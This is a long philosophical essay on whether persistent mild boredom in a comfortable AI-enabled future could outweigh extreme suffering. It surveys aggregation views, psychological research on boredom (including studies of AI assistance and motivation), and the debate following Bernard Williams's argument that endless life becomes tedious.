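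The ranking of a bored future depends greatly on what the important component includes. Nebel leaves this open but suggests that it could include knowledge and friendship, or whether a life is meaningful. Being bored for part of the day is a trivial loss, but a life without meaning might score zero on the important component. No number of such lives, however pleasant, would then be as good as enough meaningful ones. A comfortable, meaningless future would therefore be an enormous shortfall, though still not as bad as a future of agony.

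Minimalist views go further and deny that any goods can make up for bads. On these views, the best a life can be is free of problems such as pain, craving or frustration. Many minimalists add a threshold, which gives unbearable suffering priority over everything milder. Their strongest argument is that if happiness can always make up for suffering, then slightly more pleasure for enough blissful people would justify creating people to be tortured. Minimalists avoid this conclusion, and those who add a threshold also avoid the reverse repugnant conclusion.

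Minimalists without a threshold add up mild bads just as the total view does, but they count no goods that could offset them. Consider 10^15 lives, each with 6 units of goods and half a unit of boredom. On the total view these lives are worth 5.5 × 10^15. On a summing minimalist view they are worth −5 × 10^14, so an empty future would be better. Two people who both describe themselves as focused on suffering could therefore disagree about boredom, with one treating any amount of it as less bad than any amount of agony and the other concluding that it makes an otherwise happy future worse than an empty one.

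### Where the threshold falls

The standard objection to lexical views uses the same series of small steps. If no amount of the last pain is worse than the first, then at least one step fails to make things worse, however long or widespread the next pain is. Say that torture has an intensity of 1,000, a hangnail has an intensity of 1, and the threshold is at 700. One person suffering at 700 would then be worse than any number of people suffering at 699. Pummer calls this kind of view hypersensitive. Thornley, in *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*, reaches a similar result for good lives: either some good life is better than any number of slightly worse ones, or very many populations can't be ranked against each other.

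Lexicalists can reply that a small change in intensity may matter a great deal, because at some point a person who was coping stops coping. This fairly describes some kinds of pain, and it gives a reason to draw a line at that point. But it shows at most that crossing the line is serious, not that saving one person from crossing it is worth more than relieving ten billion people who are close to crossing it.

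They can also point out that everyone accepts one threshold of this kind. No number of neutral experiences is as bad as one faint pain, even though the two are almost the same. This is true, but the threshold at zero separates bad experiences from ones that aren't bad, whereas the lexical threshold has to separate one terrible experience from another.

A better reply is to blur the threshold. For example, between intensities of 600 and 800, there may be no fact about how much of a milder pain equals a given amount of a worse one. Then no single step has to account for the whole difference, but agony above the range would still be worse than any amount of discomfort below it. This is the other horn of Thornley's dilemma, and it leaves many comparisons inside the range without an answer. Hájek and Rabinowicz propose something subtler for the version of the argument that leads to Parfit's conclusion.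 They suggest that some populations in the series are only "almost better" than the ones before. Since "almost better" isn't transitive, it doesn't follow that the last population is better than the first. If this works for pain too, it would explain why each step seems plausible even though the conclusion doesn't.

One could instead keep the single scale and put a limit on how bad a mild pain can get, however long it lasts. Pummer finds this implausible and gives an example in which a coin toss decides whether you die at once or endure a very long period of pain first. You can have a candy bar before you die if the coin comes up heads, but only if you agree that the pain on tails will last vastly longer. Hardly anyone should take that deal. But if the badness of pain has a limit, a long enough pain is already so close to it that the extra time adds less badness than the candy bar adds good,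 and the deal is worth taking. A limit would also mean that a bored civilization's second billion years of boredom added almost no badness.

### Harms that are close enough to compete

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, starts from two judgments that many people share. They would save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but they would save one person from death rather than any number from a very minor harm. The total view can't explain the second judgment, while a rule of always helping whoever is worst off can't explain the first. Voorhoeve explains both with a principle called Aggregate Relevant Claims, under which we should add up people's claims to be helped, but only those serious enough to be relevant to the strongest competing claim.

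*Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* describes Voorhoeve's test, one of several accounts of what makes a claim relevant. The test is whether someone could permissibly prefer saving themselves from the smaller harm to saving another person from the larger one. You may not save your own finger instead of someone else's life, so losing a finger doesn't count against losing a life. Similarly, you may not let someone be tortured to relieve your own slight boredom, so boredom doesn't count against torture, however many people are bored.

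The best-known objection to limited aggregation is Joe Horton's "fatal dilemma". On some versions of the view, adding claims to both a losing group and a winning group can make the losing group win, even though the winning group gains more new claims, and stronger ones. On other versions, two groups can each lose to a rival group, yet win when they are merged and their rivals are merged too. Hart denies that this is fatal, or even a dilemma. At a minimum, it shows that a view will sometimes give surprising results if whether a claim counts depends on which other claims are present.

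Very long-lasting mild harms complicate limited aggregation, which compares what is at stake for each person, because that depends on how long the person lives. Ten billion people who are each slightly bored for a million years endure 10^16 person-years of boredom, and so do 10^14 people who are each slightly bored for a century. Each short-lived person's complaint is too small to compete with torture, but if boredom adds up within a life, each long-lived person's complaint is ten thousand times as large and might be serious enough to compete. Limited aggregation could therefore give the boredom of the larger, short-lived population no weight against torture, while giving weight to the same amount of boredom in the smaller, long-lived one.

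Limited aggregation is also a view about whom to help, and it doesn't by itself rank outcomes. It applies most naturally to people who will exist whatever we do. Different AI futures would contain different people, and it isn't clear that someone who would not otherwise have existed has a claim against mild boredom.

### How health researchers add up mild harms

Outside philosophy, people sum mild and severe harms all the time. The largest attempt is the Global Burden of Disease study, which the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle coordinates. Its researchers give each state of ill health a disability weight between 0, for full health, and 1, for a state as bad as being dead. Mild back pain has a weight of 0.020, a tension-type headache 0.037 while it lasts, and acute schizophrenia 0.778. To find the years lived with disability that a condition causes in a given year, they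 multiply the time people spend in each state by its weight and add up the results. (The study's overall measure also includes years of life lost to early death.)

By these weights, a year of acute schizophrenia for one person is as bad as a year of mild back pain for 39 people. The table gives the study's rounded worldwide estimates for four conditions, which come from different years.

| Condition | Year | People affected | Years lived with disability | Average per person |
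|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low back pain | 2020 | 619 million | about 70 million | 0.11 |
| Migraine | 2016 | 1.04 billion | 45 million | 0.04 |
| Tension-type headache | 2016 | 1.89 billion | 7 million | 0.004 |
| Schizophrenia | 2019 | 24 million | 15 million | 0.64 |

Low back pain causes over four times as much disability as schizophrenia, though it is much milder on average. But tension-type headache causes only half as much disability as schizophrenia despite affecting about eighty times as many people, because the headaches are mild and most of those affected don't have one most of the time. The back pain total also includes severe cases with disability weights above 0.3, so it doesn't measure purely mild harm.

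The weights come from surveys in which members of the public read short descriptions of two people and say which one is healthier. The person they choose may not be the one who suffers less. Most respondents have never had the conditions they are judging. The results also depend heavily on the method. When the researchers changed it for the 2010 edition, the weight for blindness fell from about 0.6 to about 0.2. An error of that size in the weight for a condition affecting a billion people could easily change the condition's rank.

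For the comparison with torture, the upper limit is a bigger problem. Because no weight can exceed 1, a year of the worst possible agony could never count for more than fifty years of mild back pain. A person in such agony might well say that it was much worse than being dead. The study shows that summing across a moderate range of severity is useful and widely accepted, but its scale leaves out the extremes that lexical views are about, and it includes no weight for boredom.

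### Which views let boredom compete with agony

Persistent mild disvalue can outweigh extreme suffering on the total view and on minimalist views without a threshold, but not on lexical views or on views that cap the total badness of mild harms at a low enough level. Limited aggregation rules this out when each person's harm is small, but may allow it when people live long enough for their boredom to become a serious harm. Those who give up transitivity can deny that boredom outweighs agony in a direct comparison, but they then have no stable ranking of futures.

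The arguments for summing are stronger than the intuition against it, mainly because every way of rejecting a step in them has an implication that looks about as bad as their conclusion. They are not decisive, since a blurred threshold avoids the worst of the objections. But even a blurred threshold has a drastic effect under uncertainty. If preventing agony always comes before preventing boredom, and we weigh outcomes by their probability, the smallest change in the chance of agony takes priority over any amount of certain boredom. In the earlier comparison, avoiding the terrible future would then take priority, however unlikely it was and however much mild harm the other future contained.

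The two approaches can rank the harms within a single future differently. Suppose one person in a billion lives in torment in a future of 10^15 people, and the rest have mildly bad lives because they are bored. On the total view, the million tormented lives contribute −10^8 and the boredom about −5 × 10^14, so boredom accounts for nearly all the disvalue. On a lexical view, the torment takes priority, and boredom matters only when comparing options that leave the torment unchanged.

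## Boredom: what it is and how much of it people feel

The comparisons so far have assumed that boredom lowers the value of a life by about half a unit. Psychologists have studied what boredom is and how often people feel it, but they haven't measured it in these units.

*The Unengaged Mind* (Eastwood et al., 2012) reviews several traditions of boredom research and proposes a definition that fits them all, "the aversive experience of wanting, but being unable, to engage in satisfying activity." Someone who lies in the sun and lets their mind drift is resting rather than bored, because they aren't trying to engage with anything. An apathetic person doesn't want to engage. Depression often brings anhedonia and avolition. *Exploring emerging psychopathological characteristics and challenges of novel depression subtypes* defines anhedonia as the inability to enjoy what one used to enjoy, and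 avolition as a lack of motivation to start or keep up purposeful activities. A bored person is still motivated and would be glad of something enjoyable to do, though people can be bored and depressed at once.

Boredom is also different from having a meaningless life. Van Tilburg and Igou compared boredom with other negative emotions in *Boredom begs to differ* (2017) and found that bored people typically see little meaning in their situation and pay little attention to it. But seeing little meaning in a situation is a judgment about that situation, which may last ten minutes. A nurse can be bored during a quiet night shift in a job she finds deeply meaningful, and someone can spend months absorbed in a video game they consider pointless.

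On Eastwood's definition, people who have lost all ambition and don't miss it are not bored, and neither are Parfit's contented listeners to muzak, though something else may be wrong with their lives.

### Why abundance neither causes nor cures it

Westgate and Wilson, in *Boring thoughts and bored minds* (2018), trace boredom to two kinds of mismatch. An activity may demand more or less attention than a person can give it, or it may not serve any goal the person values. Either is enough to cause boredom. Suppose someone in a world without work takes up the violin. Beginners' exercises soon bore them because they are too easy, and a difficult concerto bores them because they can't keep up with it. A piece at the right level may still bore them if they see no point in learning to play. *Connected by Boredom*, in its summary of the model, explains that people may reach flow, a state of deep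 and enjoyable concentration, when an activity is at the right level and matters to them.

Wealth doesn't guarantee either match. It can free people from repetitive jobs, but it can also remove the goals that made some tedious tasks worth doing. *Contemporary myths on boredom* argues that hunter-gatherers could be bored too, because they spent much less time on survival than people do now and because dull tasks can bore even someone who is always busy. Advanced AI could probably solve half of the violinist's problem by choosing pieces of exactly the right difficulty, but giving the violinist a reason to play is harder, especially if machines play better.

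A second account explains boredom by its function. In *Boredom signals deviation from a cognitive homeostatic set point* (2025), Trudel, Risko and colleagues compare it to the signals that keep the body in balance. Boredom prompts people to find a better use for their minds, just as thirst prompts them to drink. The set point here is a level of mental engagement, not the level of wellbeing to which people are said to return after good or bad events. Trudel and colleagues attribute chronic boredom to a fault in how some people regulate their engagement.

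The two accounts are compatible, since a mismatch can set off the signal. If the functional account is right, though, boredom that lasts for centuries needs further explanation. Either people's regulation has gone wrong, or they keep looking for something better to do and can't find it.

### How often people are bored

In *Bored in the USA* (2017), the largest study of everyday boredom, Chin and colleagues asked 3,867 American adults to report their activities and emotions every half hour for up to ten days. Of the participants, 63% reported being bored at least once, but boredom appeared in only about 3% of the more than 1.1 million reports, or roughly four hours per person over the whole period. Boredom was more common among men, young people, unmarried people and people on low incomes.

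People may not report faint boredom, so the true share could be higher. Even so, in a future where people were bored most of the time, boredom would be more than fifteen times as common as these Americans reported. The reported share is also far below the roughly 40% of waking time that people in one study wanted to skip. The two samples differ, but the gap is so wide that people would probably not describe most of the time they wanted to skip as boring.

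Retirees are perhaps the closest equivalent today to people whom AI has freed from work. *Loneliness, boredom, and leisure in later life* (Janke, An and colleagues, 2026) studied 551 Americans aged 50 to 101, with an average age of almost 70, though not all of them had retired. Participants rated statements such as "I find it hard to entertain myself" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 1.97, so the typical participant disagreed. People who took part in leisure activities more often were less prone to boredom (correlation −0.38), but boredom may also keep people from taking up activities, and poor health could cause both boredom and inactivity.

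Older people in worse health gave similar answers. Among the geriatric patients in *The association between boredom proneness, functional status, and views on ageing* (2025), 82.5% had no difficulty entertaining themselves, but 30% often or always found their activities repetitive or monotonous. A sizeable minority of people who can amuse themselves may therefore still find their days dull.

Unemployed people, who also have plenty of free time, are much more bored. *Psychological Distress, Loneliness, and Boredom Among the General Population of Tyrol, Austria* reports a survey from the COVID-19 pandemic that measured boredom on a scale from 8 to 56.

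| Group | Average boredom score |
|---|---|
| Unemployed people | 33.2 |
| Aged 18–29 | 30.0 |
| Aged 30–49 | 25.6 |
| Aged 50–69 | 23.3 |
| Aged 70 and over | 24.5 |
| Everyone surveyed | 25.9 |

Free time alone evidently doesn't determine how bored people are. But neither group is a good model for a world without work. Many unemployed people have little money and didn't choose to stop working, and the pandemic had closed many of the places where they might have spent their time. Retirees can look back on decades in which other people needed their work, unlike someone born after AI had taken over every job.

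### Whether digital media have made it worse

Tam and Inzlicht argue in *People are increasingly bored in our digital age* (2024) that boredom has increased, and that digital media may be partly responsible because they divide people's attention and raise the level of engagement that people want. If boredom came from a lack of things to do, easy access to entertainment should have reduced it. The New Statesman (2024) cites one of the trends behind their argument, which is that the proportion of American students who agreed that "I am often bored" rose by more than one per cent a year between 2010 and 2017. A starting share of 20% would have grown to at least 27% if this means percentage points, but to only a little over 21% if it means a relative increase.

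Most of the studies Tam and Inzlicht rely on are about adolescents and young adults, as PsyPost's *Research suggests people are getting more bored* points out. The reported rise in boredom coincided with the spread of smartphones, but this doesn't show that smartphones caused it.

Their experiments are better evidence for the mechanism. Tam and Inzlicht, in *Fast-forward to boredom* (2024), studied people who switch between online videos or skip ahead in them. In the first of seven experiments, 140 Americans switched more often when the videos were boring (PsyPost, *New psychology research shows digital switching to avoid boredom often backfires*). Later experiments showed that switching made people more bored, although they did it to escape boredom. This complicates the functional account, because people can act on the signal to find something better and end up more bored. But digital media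 don't always have this effect. *Effect of task nature during short digital deprivation on time perception* cites research in which smartphones reduced boredom, especially when people were mentally involved in what they were doing on them.

### What happens when AI does part of the work

The most direct evidence on AI and boredom comes from four experiments by Wu and colleagues (2025) with more than 3,500 participants. People did short office tasks, such as writing a Facebook post, an email or a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and then did a second unaided, while others had no help with either (Braun 2025, *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*).

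AI improved the work. But when people moved on to the unaided task, their intrinsic motivation (interest in a task for its own sake) fell by an average of 11% and their boredom rose by an average of 20%, according to the researchers' summary, *Research: Gen AI Makes People More Productive—and Less Motivated*. People who worked without AI throughout stayed about the same. These are percentage changes in average ratings, so a group whose boredom started at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, for example, would have risen to 3.

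The boredom appeared in a task people had to do themselves after losing access to the AI. So the result is weak evidence that people would be bored in a future where AI was always available. It is more relevant to people like the translator described earlier, who keep doing by hand what a machine does better. They would face the contrast between assisted and unassisted work every day, though they might get used to it.

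Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* describes the closest thing to a replication, an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2026). The experiment measured enjoyment and satisfaction rather than boredom, and took only 20 to 30 minutes. About 270 professionals did a writing task without AI, in collaboration with AI, or by copying and pasting what the AI wrote. All then did a second task without AI.

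Copying and pasting reduced how meaningful people found the work by almost 10%, but raised their enjoyment and satisfaction ratings by up to 29%. This resembles the future of hedonic stasis, in which pleasure rises as meaning falls. In the second task, those who had copied and pasted were 21% less satisfied with the result than those who had written by hand from the start, while those who had collaborated with the AI had no comparable drop. The lower satisfaction in the second task again depends on taking the AI away.

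In other experiments too, people often enjoyed AI assistance while they had it. Contractor and Reyes (2026) found in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* that undergraduates who used AI to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it enjoyed learning more than those who worked alone. In *Neural and Cognitive Impacts of AI* (2025), an assistant made answering exam questions and writing a poem more enjoyable, but not writing a personal reflection. The effects were small, accounting for about 8% of the variance in enjoyment for the exam questions and 5% for the poem.

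The difficulties people have after losing AI help also seem real, though they may not all involve boredom. In one experiment from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people did reading problems, and about half of them had AI help until the last three. On those three, the people who had lost their help solved 76% and the others 89%, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. The people who had lost their help also skipped more problems, perhaps because they were bored, were less confident, or had learned less.

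Effects on meaning can be much smaller when AI doesn't take over the participant's own task. Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, asked 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands to judge slogans for a health campaign. Everyone saw the same slogans, but some people were told that an AI had written them. Being told this lowered the perceived meaning of the task by about 0.07 standard deviations. If you picked one person from each group at random, the person in the AI group would find the task less meaningful about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

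Nikolova and colleagues also review evidence over longer periods. In one experiment, access to ChatGPT increased job satisfaction, but the increase was gone two weeks later. Studies of whole workforces have mostly found little relation between AI and job satisfaction. This is only moderately reassuring, because generative AI accounted for 5.2% of American working hours in early 2026, so those studies can't show what happens when AI does nearly everything.

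### How unpleasant ordinary boredom is

The best-known evidence that boredom is very unpleasant comes from *Just Think* (2014), in which Timothy Wilson and colleagues left people alone with their thoughts for 15 minutes. Participants could press a button to give themselves an electric shock that they had already tried and said they would pay to avoid. Twelve of the 18 men and six of the 24 women pressed it at least once. The researchers concluded that being alone with their thoughts was so unpleasant that it drove many people to shock themselves.

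Fox and colleagues objected in *Is thinking really aversive?* (2014) that 57% of participants never pressed the button and only 17% pressed it more than twice. Each shock probably lasted no more than a second or two, so nearly everyone spent almost the whole session thinking. This fairly corrects the idea that people prefer shocks to thought, but it doesn't show that they enjoyed thinking, since people who seek relief only briefly may still have been uncomfortable. Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues replied in *Would you fund this movie?* (2014) that they too had expected people to enjoy thinking, and were surprised that people didn't enjoy it much even when they had time to prepare and could choose their topics.

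A larger problem is that people may shock themselves for reasons that have little to do with how unpleasant the session is. In the experiments reported in *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* (2022), between 63% and 89% of participants pressed the button. Helping people think pleasant thoughts made the session more pleasant than helping them think unpleasant ones, but had no significant effect on the shocks. If people were mainly trying to escape unpleasantness, those in the more pleasant session should have pressed the button less. They may simply have been curious, or wanted something to happen. The number of shocks is therefore a poor measure of how bad boredom feels.

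The study of older Americans is more useful. After Janke and colleagues allowed for loneliness, leisure and other differences, people who were one standard deviation more prone to boredom scored about 0.15 points lower for positive feelings on a five-point scale. People who were highly prone to boredom and seldom took part in leisure activities still averaged 3.22, above the middle of the scale. That midpoint isn't the point where a life is neither good nor bad overall, and we can't tell from the study how much of the difference boredom caused. But the results are more consistent with lives that are good overall and contain a chronic mild bad than with lives that are mildly bad overall.

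Small average differences can hide people whose boredom is severe. *The Effect of Boredom on College Students' Meaning in Life* describes boredom as sometimes trivial and passing, but increasingly distressing when prolonged. If that is right, multiplying the intensity of a dull afternoon by a million years would underestimate the harm. If people instead get used to boredom, as they do to many changes in their circumstances, the same calculation would overestimate it. None of this research covers lives longer than ordinary human ones. The experiments lasted minutes, Chin and colleagues followed people for days, and the oldest person in the study by Janke and colleagues was 101.

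## Williams's argument that endless life must become tedious

Nobody has lived for centuries, so philosophers who ask whether such a life would be boring have to rely on argument and fiction. Bernard Williams began the modern debate with *The Makropulos Case* (1973), which takes its title from a play by Karel Čapek and the opera that Leoš Janáček based on it. Elina Makropulos, or EM, is the daughter of a court physician to a sixteenth-century emperor. Her father tried out an elixir of life on her, and she has now been 42 for three hundred years. At 342, she finds everything joyless, and singing and silence are the same to her. She refuses to drink the elixir again and dies, and a young woman destroys the formula while some older men protest. (As Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, point out, EM is 337 in the play, and it was Williams who was 42 when he gave the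 lecture behind his paper.)

Williams thought that anyone who lived long enough would end up like EM, and that it is therefore good that we die, although we may die too early. His argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of desire. A conditional desire is one that a person has only on the assumption that she will be alive. Someone who wants to eat whenever she is hungry has no reason to stay alive in order to eat, since she won't be hungry if she is dead. A categorical desire doesn't depend on that assumption, so it can give a person a reason to go on living. Williams argued that if someone considers suicide and decides against it, a categorical desire must have moved her to go on. It could be a wish to raise a child or to see the world, and most people have several such desires at once.

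We can set out the argument in steps:

1. A person has reason to go on living only as long as she has categorical desires.
2. An endless life is worth wanting only if the person living it is still me, and if it suits the aims I have now.
3. If my character stays the same, I will eventually satisfy all the categorical desires open to me or lose interest in them.
4. Without categorical desires, I will be permanently bored or indifferent.
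5. So if my character stays the same, an endless life will eventually give me no reason to go on with it.

Premise 2 creates a dilemma. If EM's character stays constant, she runs out of things to live for. If it changes enough to give her new interests, the later person may not be EM, or may live a life that EM has no reason to look forward to. Williams wrote mostly about the first case, in which EM becomes bored.

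### Do we need categorical desires to have a reason to live?

*Reconsidering Categorical Desire Views* (2015) contrasts views like Williams's, on which death is bad because it thwarts categorical desires, with the more popular view that death is bad because it deprives people of goods they would have had. On the popular view, a good dinner next week counts in favor of being alive next week, whether or not one has any projects. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin describe an endless, comfortable life with good meals and beautiful music every week and great sex once a month. They agree that it leaves out most of what people care about, such as love and achievement, but find it implausible that someone living it would have no reason to prefer going on.

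Williams can plausibly reply that if this person wants to stay alive for the meals and the music, then her desire for them is categorical, and premise 1 still holds. But this reply makes premise 3 harder to defend, because a desire for good meals doesn't obviously run out.

According to the podcast Mortality Matters, Ben Bradley and Kris McDaniel object that no one kind of desire can do everything Williams needs categorical desires to do, which is to give people a reason to live, explain why death is bad, and help make up a person's character. They compare a conditional desire to a conditional bet, as the blog Philosophy, et cetera (2008) explains. If the condition fails, the bet is off and nobody wins or loses.

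Suppose a man wants to finish his novel, but only if he goes on wanting to. This desire gives him a reason to live, but it doesn't explain why his death would be bad. If he dies, he stops wanting to finish the novel, so his death seems to cancel the desire rather than frustrate it. He also wants his daughter to thrive after he is gone. That desire isn't conditional on his being alive, but it gives him no reason to live if she will thrive anyway.

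This is a serious difficulty for Williams's account of death, but less so for his account of boredom. In *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*, Gorman sets aside the problems of definition and counts as a categorical desire anything that completes the sentence "I want to stay alive so that I can …". The argument about tedium requires only that a person who can't complete that sentence is in trouble.

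### Must I keep wanting what I want now?

Aaron Smuts reads premise 2 as requiring an immortal to keep exactly the desires she has now. He objects that this is far too demanding, since we don't require anything like it of an ordinary life. A woman of seventy may want few of the things she wanted at twenty, and her life can be good throughout if her interests overlap as they change.

Gorman thinks Williams meant instead that a person's character limits which new desires she can acquire. Anyone can take up tennis, but nobody can become interested in it just by deciding that an interest would be useful. Someone who took it up only to avoid boredom would be like a passenger who is "interested" in finding her seat on the plane only because she wants to get to London. As Williams put it elsewhere, "I must deliberate from what I am." So even if there are infinitely many possible pursuits, each person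 may be able to care about only a finite number of them.

This is a much better argument than the one Smuts attacks, but it doesn't show that the number of pursuits open to a person is finite. Gorman points out that if we start with infinitely many pursuits and rule out a finite number, infinitely many remain, so the argument needs a stricter limit. On Gorman's reading, Williams simply took the stricter limit to be a fact about human psychology. The limit may also be looser than the plane example suggests. Children whose parents make them practice the piano sometimes come to love it, and an immortal who took up tennis for a bad reason might likewise find after a decade that she had a good reason to play.

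### Pleasures that can be repeated

The best-known objection to premise 3 comes from John Martin Fischer's *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994). Fischer distinguishes repeatable pleasures from self-exhausting ones, which people don't want again once they have had them, such as finding out who committed the murder in a detective story. Good food, music and sex are repeatable if suitably spread out, as summarized on the blog Against Professional Philosophy (2020). People might tire of a favorite dish within a week if they ate it at every meal, but still enjoy it after a thousand years if they ate it once a month. Williams seems to have assumed that all pleasures are eventually self-exhausting.

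Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote an earlier philosopher, Corliss Lamont, who had been drinking water for sixty-two years and still loved it. They also extend the argument from pleasures to projects that are not about oneself. People who want to cure diseases may never finish, because new diseases keep appearing. Someone who tries to read every interesting novel will finish the list and find that other people have written more. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) gives the similar example of a scientist who wants to know how the universe works.

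Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin suggest that Williams's supporters may be imagining life as a library with a large but fixed number of books, all of which an immortal would eventually read. They have in mind Shelly Kagan, who imagines someone who has seen billions of great works of art. There are always paintings this person hasn't seen, but none that are new in a way that can still engage him. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin reply that this treats art as a source of information. They add that nobody would claim to have had so many friends that friendship had nothing left to offer.

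A defender of Williams can reply that Lamont went on enjoying water because he kept getting thirsty, and the desire to drink when thirsty is a standard example of a conditional desire. Gorman argues more generally that people get bored when things stop being interesting, even if they are still pleasant. On Gorman's theory, each thing has certain features that a given person can come to care about, and she uses them up by thinking about, remembering and judging them. A mathematician who is sick of her work after seven hours has only temporarily stopped noticing what is interesting in it, but someone who has seen a favorite film hundreds of times may have nothing left to notice. On this view, the library is a fair comparison after all, and the question is whether any book in a person's own library is both endless and endlessly interesting.

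This deals well with water and fairly well with food. It is less convincing about friendship, because friends change and do new things, and even someone who has known a thousand people can meet someone new. Projects are somewhere in between. If AI did all the medical research, new diseases would create more work for AI but none for people.

Mortality Matters offers another argument for repeatable pleasures, which is that repetition can't exhaust the value of something valuable in itself. That may be true, but it doesn't help a person who has stopped responding to that value. A sunset can be as beautiful the hundred-thousandth time she sees it and still not move her, which is more or less what happened to EM with singing.

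### Boredom that passes and boredom that doesn't

Williams wrote that an endless life would need "something that makes boredom unthinkable". Fischer found this demand puzzling, since everyone is sometimes bored and hardly anyone concludes that life is pointless. Bortolotti and Nagasawa (2009), in *Immortality without boredom*, make a related objection. They distinguish situational boredom, which depends on a person's circumstances, from habitual boredom, which persists when those circumstances change. Repetition can cause situational boredom, but a change of activity usually cures it. Williams's argument requires boredom that no change of activity would cure, and Bortolotti and Nagasawa conclude that he has no persuasive argument that an immortal must develop it. If such boredom comes mainly from how some people regulate their attention, it could begin as easily at age thirty as at age three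 hundred.

Gorman's answer is that EM's boredom is of a special kind. The table gives examples of four kinds.

| | Bored with one thing | Bored with everything |
|---|---|---|
| It passes | Tired of a television show after four episodes in a row, but happy to watch it again later | A day on which nothing appeals |
| It doesn't | Losing interest in coin collecting for good, after years of it | Having exhausted everything that could hold one's interest, and being right about that |

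Williams described EM's boredom as "almost perceptual", an accurate response to how little her surroundings have left to offer her. Ordinary boredom is often a mistake, because the bored person feels that nothing is worth doing when something is. This difference explains why Williams could accept dull afternoons and still demand that an endless life rule boredom out. Whether anyone would ever reach the bottom right of the table still depends on premise 3.

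Jeremy Wisnewski accepts that an immortal might run out of categorical desires, but thinks they could revive. In one of his examples, an immortal wants to become the best musician ever by mastering every instrument. He succeeds after a little under a million years and, with nothing else to live for, is bored for a few hundred years. Then someone invents a new instrument, and he has a reason to live again. In the other example, an immortal who has tried every bodily pleasure finds new reasons to live in film, video and virtual reality.

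Burley (2008), in *Immortality and boredom*, finds neither example persuasive. He compares the musician to Gulliver, who enters a race against the tiny Lilliputians and wins at a brisk walk. Gulliver can't take much satisfaction in winning, and neither can an immortal who plays better than people who had only a few decades to practice. Burley thinks bodily pleasures are what Williams would expect an immortal to tire of, so by using them as an example Wisnewski assumes what he has to prove.

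Burley's point about Gulliver applies only to people who want to be better than others, and Burley grants that mastering an instrument can be satisfying for its own sake. Gorman's stronger reply is that the new instruments would have to be interestingly different. A guitar with twice as many strings might be, but a trumpet with a slightly longer bell probably wouldn't. Even so, Wisnewski's musician has a very good life by ordinary standards. If he is bored for 300 years in a million, that is 0.03% of the time, about a hundredth of the share that Chin and colleagues found among Americans.

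Hunter Steele had used such proportions in 1976 to argue that a reasonably happy man would gladly accept an eternal life in which he was bored no more of the time than before. Burley calls this incoherent on the grounds that percentages don't apply to infinite lives, but that goes too far. If someone is bored one day in ten, forever, the share of her life spent bored so far approaches 10%, and it makes sense to say that she is bored a tenth of the time. But Burley is right that proportions can mislead. A single trillion-year stretch of boredom would be 0% of an infinite life, yet few people would accept it gladly. Percentages work as usual for finite lives, however long.

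### Endless life and very long life

The argument from running out proves much less about a long life than about an endless one. Suppose that a person can care about N different projects, and that each can hold her interest for at most T years. Then she will run out within

N × T years

If she lives forever, she will run out of projects for any finite N and T. If she lives for a thousand years, or a million, whether she runs out depends on how large N and T are. With 20 projects of 15 years each, she runs out after 300 years, which is about how long EM lasted. With 10,000 projects of 20 years each, she has enough for 200,000 years. (She would run out sooner if she pursued several at once.) We can't tell which of these is closer to the truth just from knowing that N and T are finite.

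People sometimes put the argument in terms of everything that could possibly happen to someone, which makes it even weaker for finite lives. A pack of 52 cards can be in about 8 × 10^67 different orders. Someone who dealt a new order every second for a million years would get through about 3 × 10^13 of them, a negligible fraction. She would be bored long before that, because one order is much like another. So whether a long life becomes tedious depends on how fast people lose interest, which we can't work out by counting possibilities.

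Behrendt (2022), in *The Future Is Not What It Used to Be*, reads Williams as making a claim primarily about long life rather than endless life, since EM is only in her fourth century. Behrendt quotes Samuel Scheffler, who thinks Williams had found a tension in ordinary mortal life between having a character and being able to engage with the world. On this reading the argument would apply to people who live for a few centuries, but it would need evidence about how quickly interest fades, and Williams's only example of a long-lived person is fictional. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin think three hundred years is too short for everyone to run out of projects. They quote Connie Rosati, who points out that some people seem to find nearly everything interesting, while others have narrow interests and go on enjoying them.

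The kind of immortality people could have also matters. If nobody aged or fell ill, but accidents were as common as today, the average person would live for 5,775 years, according to a calculation by the longevity researcher Steven Austad that Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin cite. They use this to answer a worry they call motivation-boredom, in which people still have projects but never get around to them because there will always be time. Someone who could die in an accident can't be sure of having time. The reply isn't very strong, since an average of 5,775 years means a risk of about one in two million on any given day, which is unlikely to motivate anyone. A better reply is that most deadlines, such as the date of a concert or the years before one's children grow up, have nothing to do with death.

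A civilization could last for millions of years without anyone in it living that long. If its members each live for 300 years, Williams's argument gives a reason to expect lasting boredom only if life becomes tedious within that time. If tedium takes 10,000 years to set in, each generation will die before then, and the civilization can go on indefinitely without its members growing bored in this way.

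### Weaker conclusions

Gorman rejects premise 3 because some categorical desires may be inexhaustible. A painter can want to paint her best picture yet, succeed, and then want the same thing again, and each attempt gives her something new to think about. For someone who wants to do one good deed a day, the opportunities keep changing. Gorman allows that forgetting might also renew some people's interests. So some people might enjoy living forever, but Gorman thinks nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them, since the only way to find out is to live far longer than anyone has.

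People who are confident that they would never get bored may be wrong. Larry Temkin, who thought he would find an immortal life tedious, reported that Frances Kamm never tired of art museums and that Derek Parfit never tired of *The Marriage of Figaro*. But their decades of experience are not much evidence about whether they would still enjoy these things over the next ten thousand years.

Gorman treats the choice of whether to take the elixir as a bet. Refusing it gives a life with a value of 100. Taking it gives infinite value to someone who stays interested and infinite disvalue to someone who doesn't, and decision theory has no good way of weighing one infinity against the other. Gorman therefore recommends great caution.

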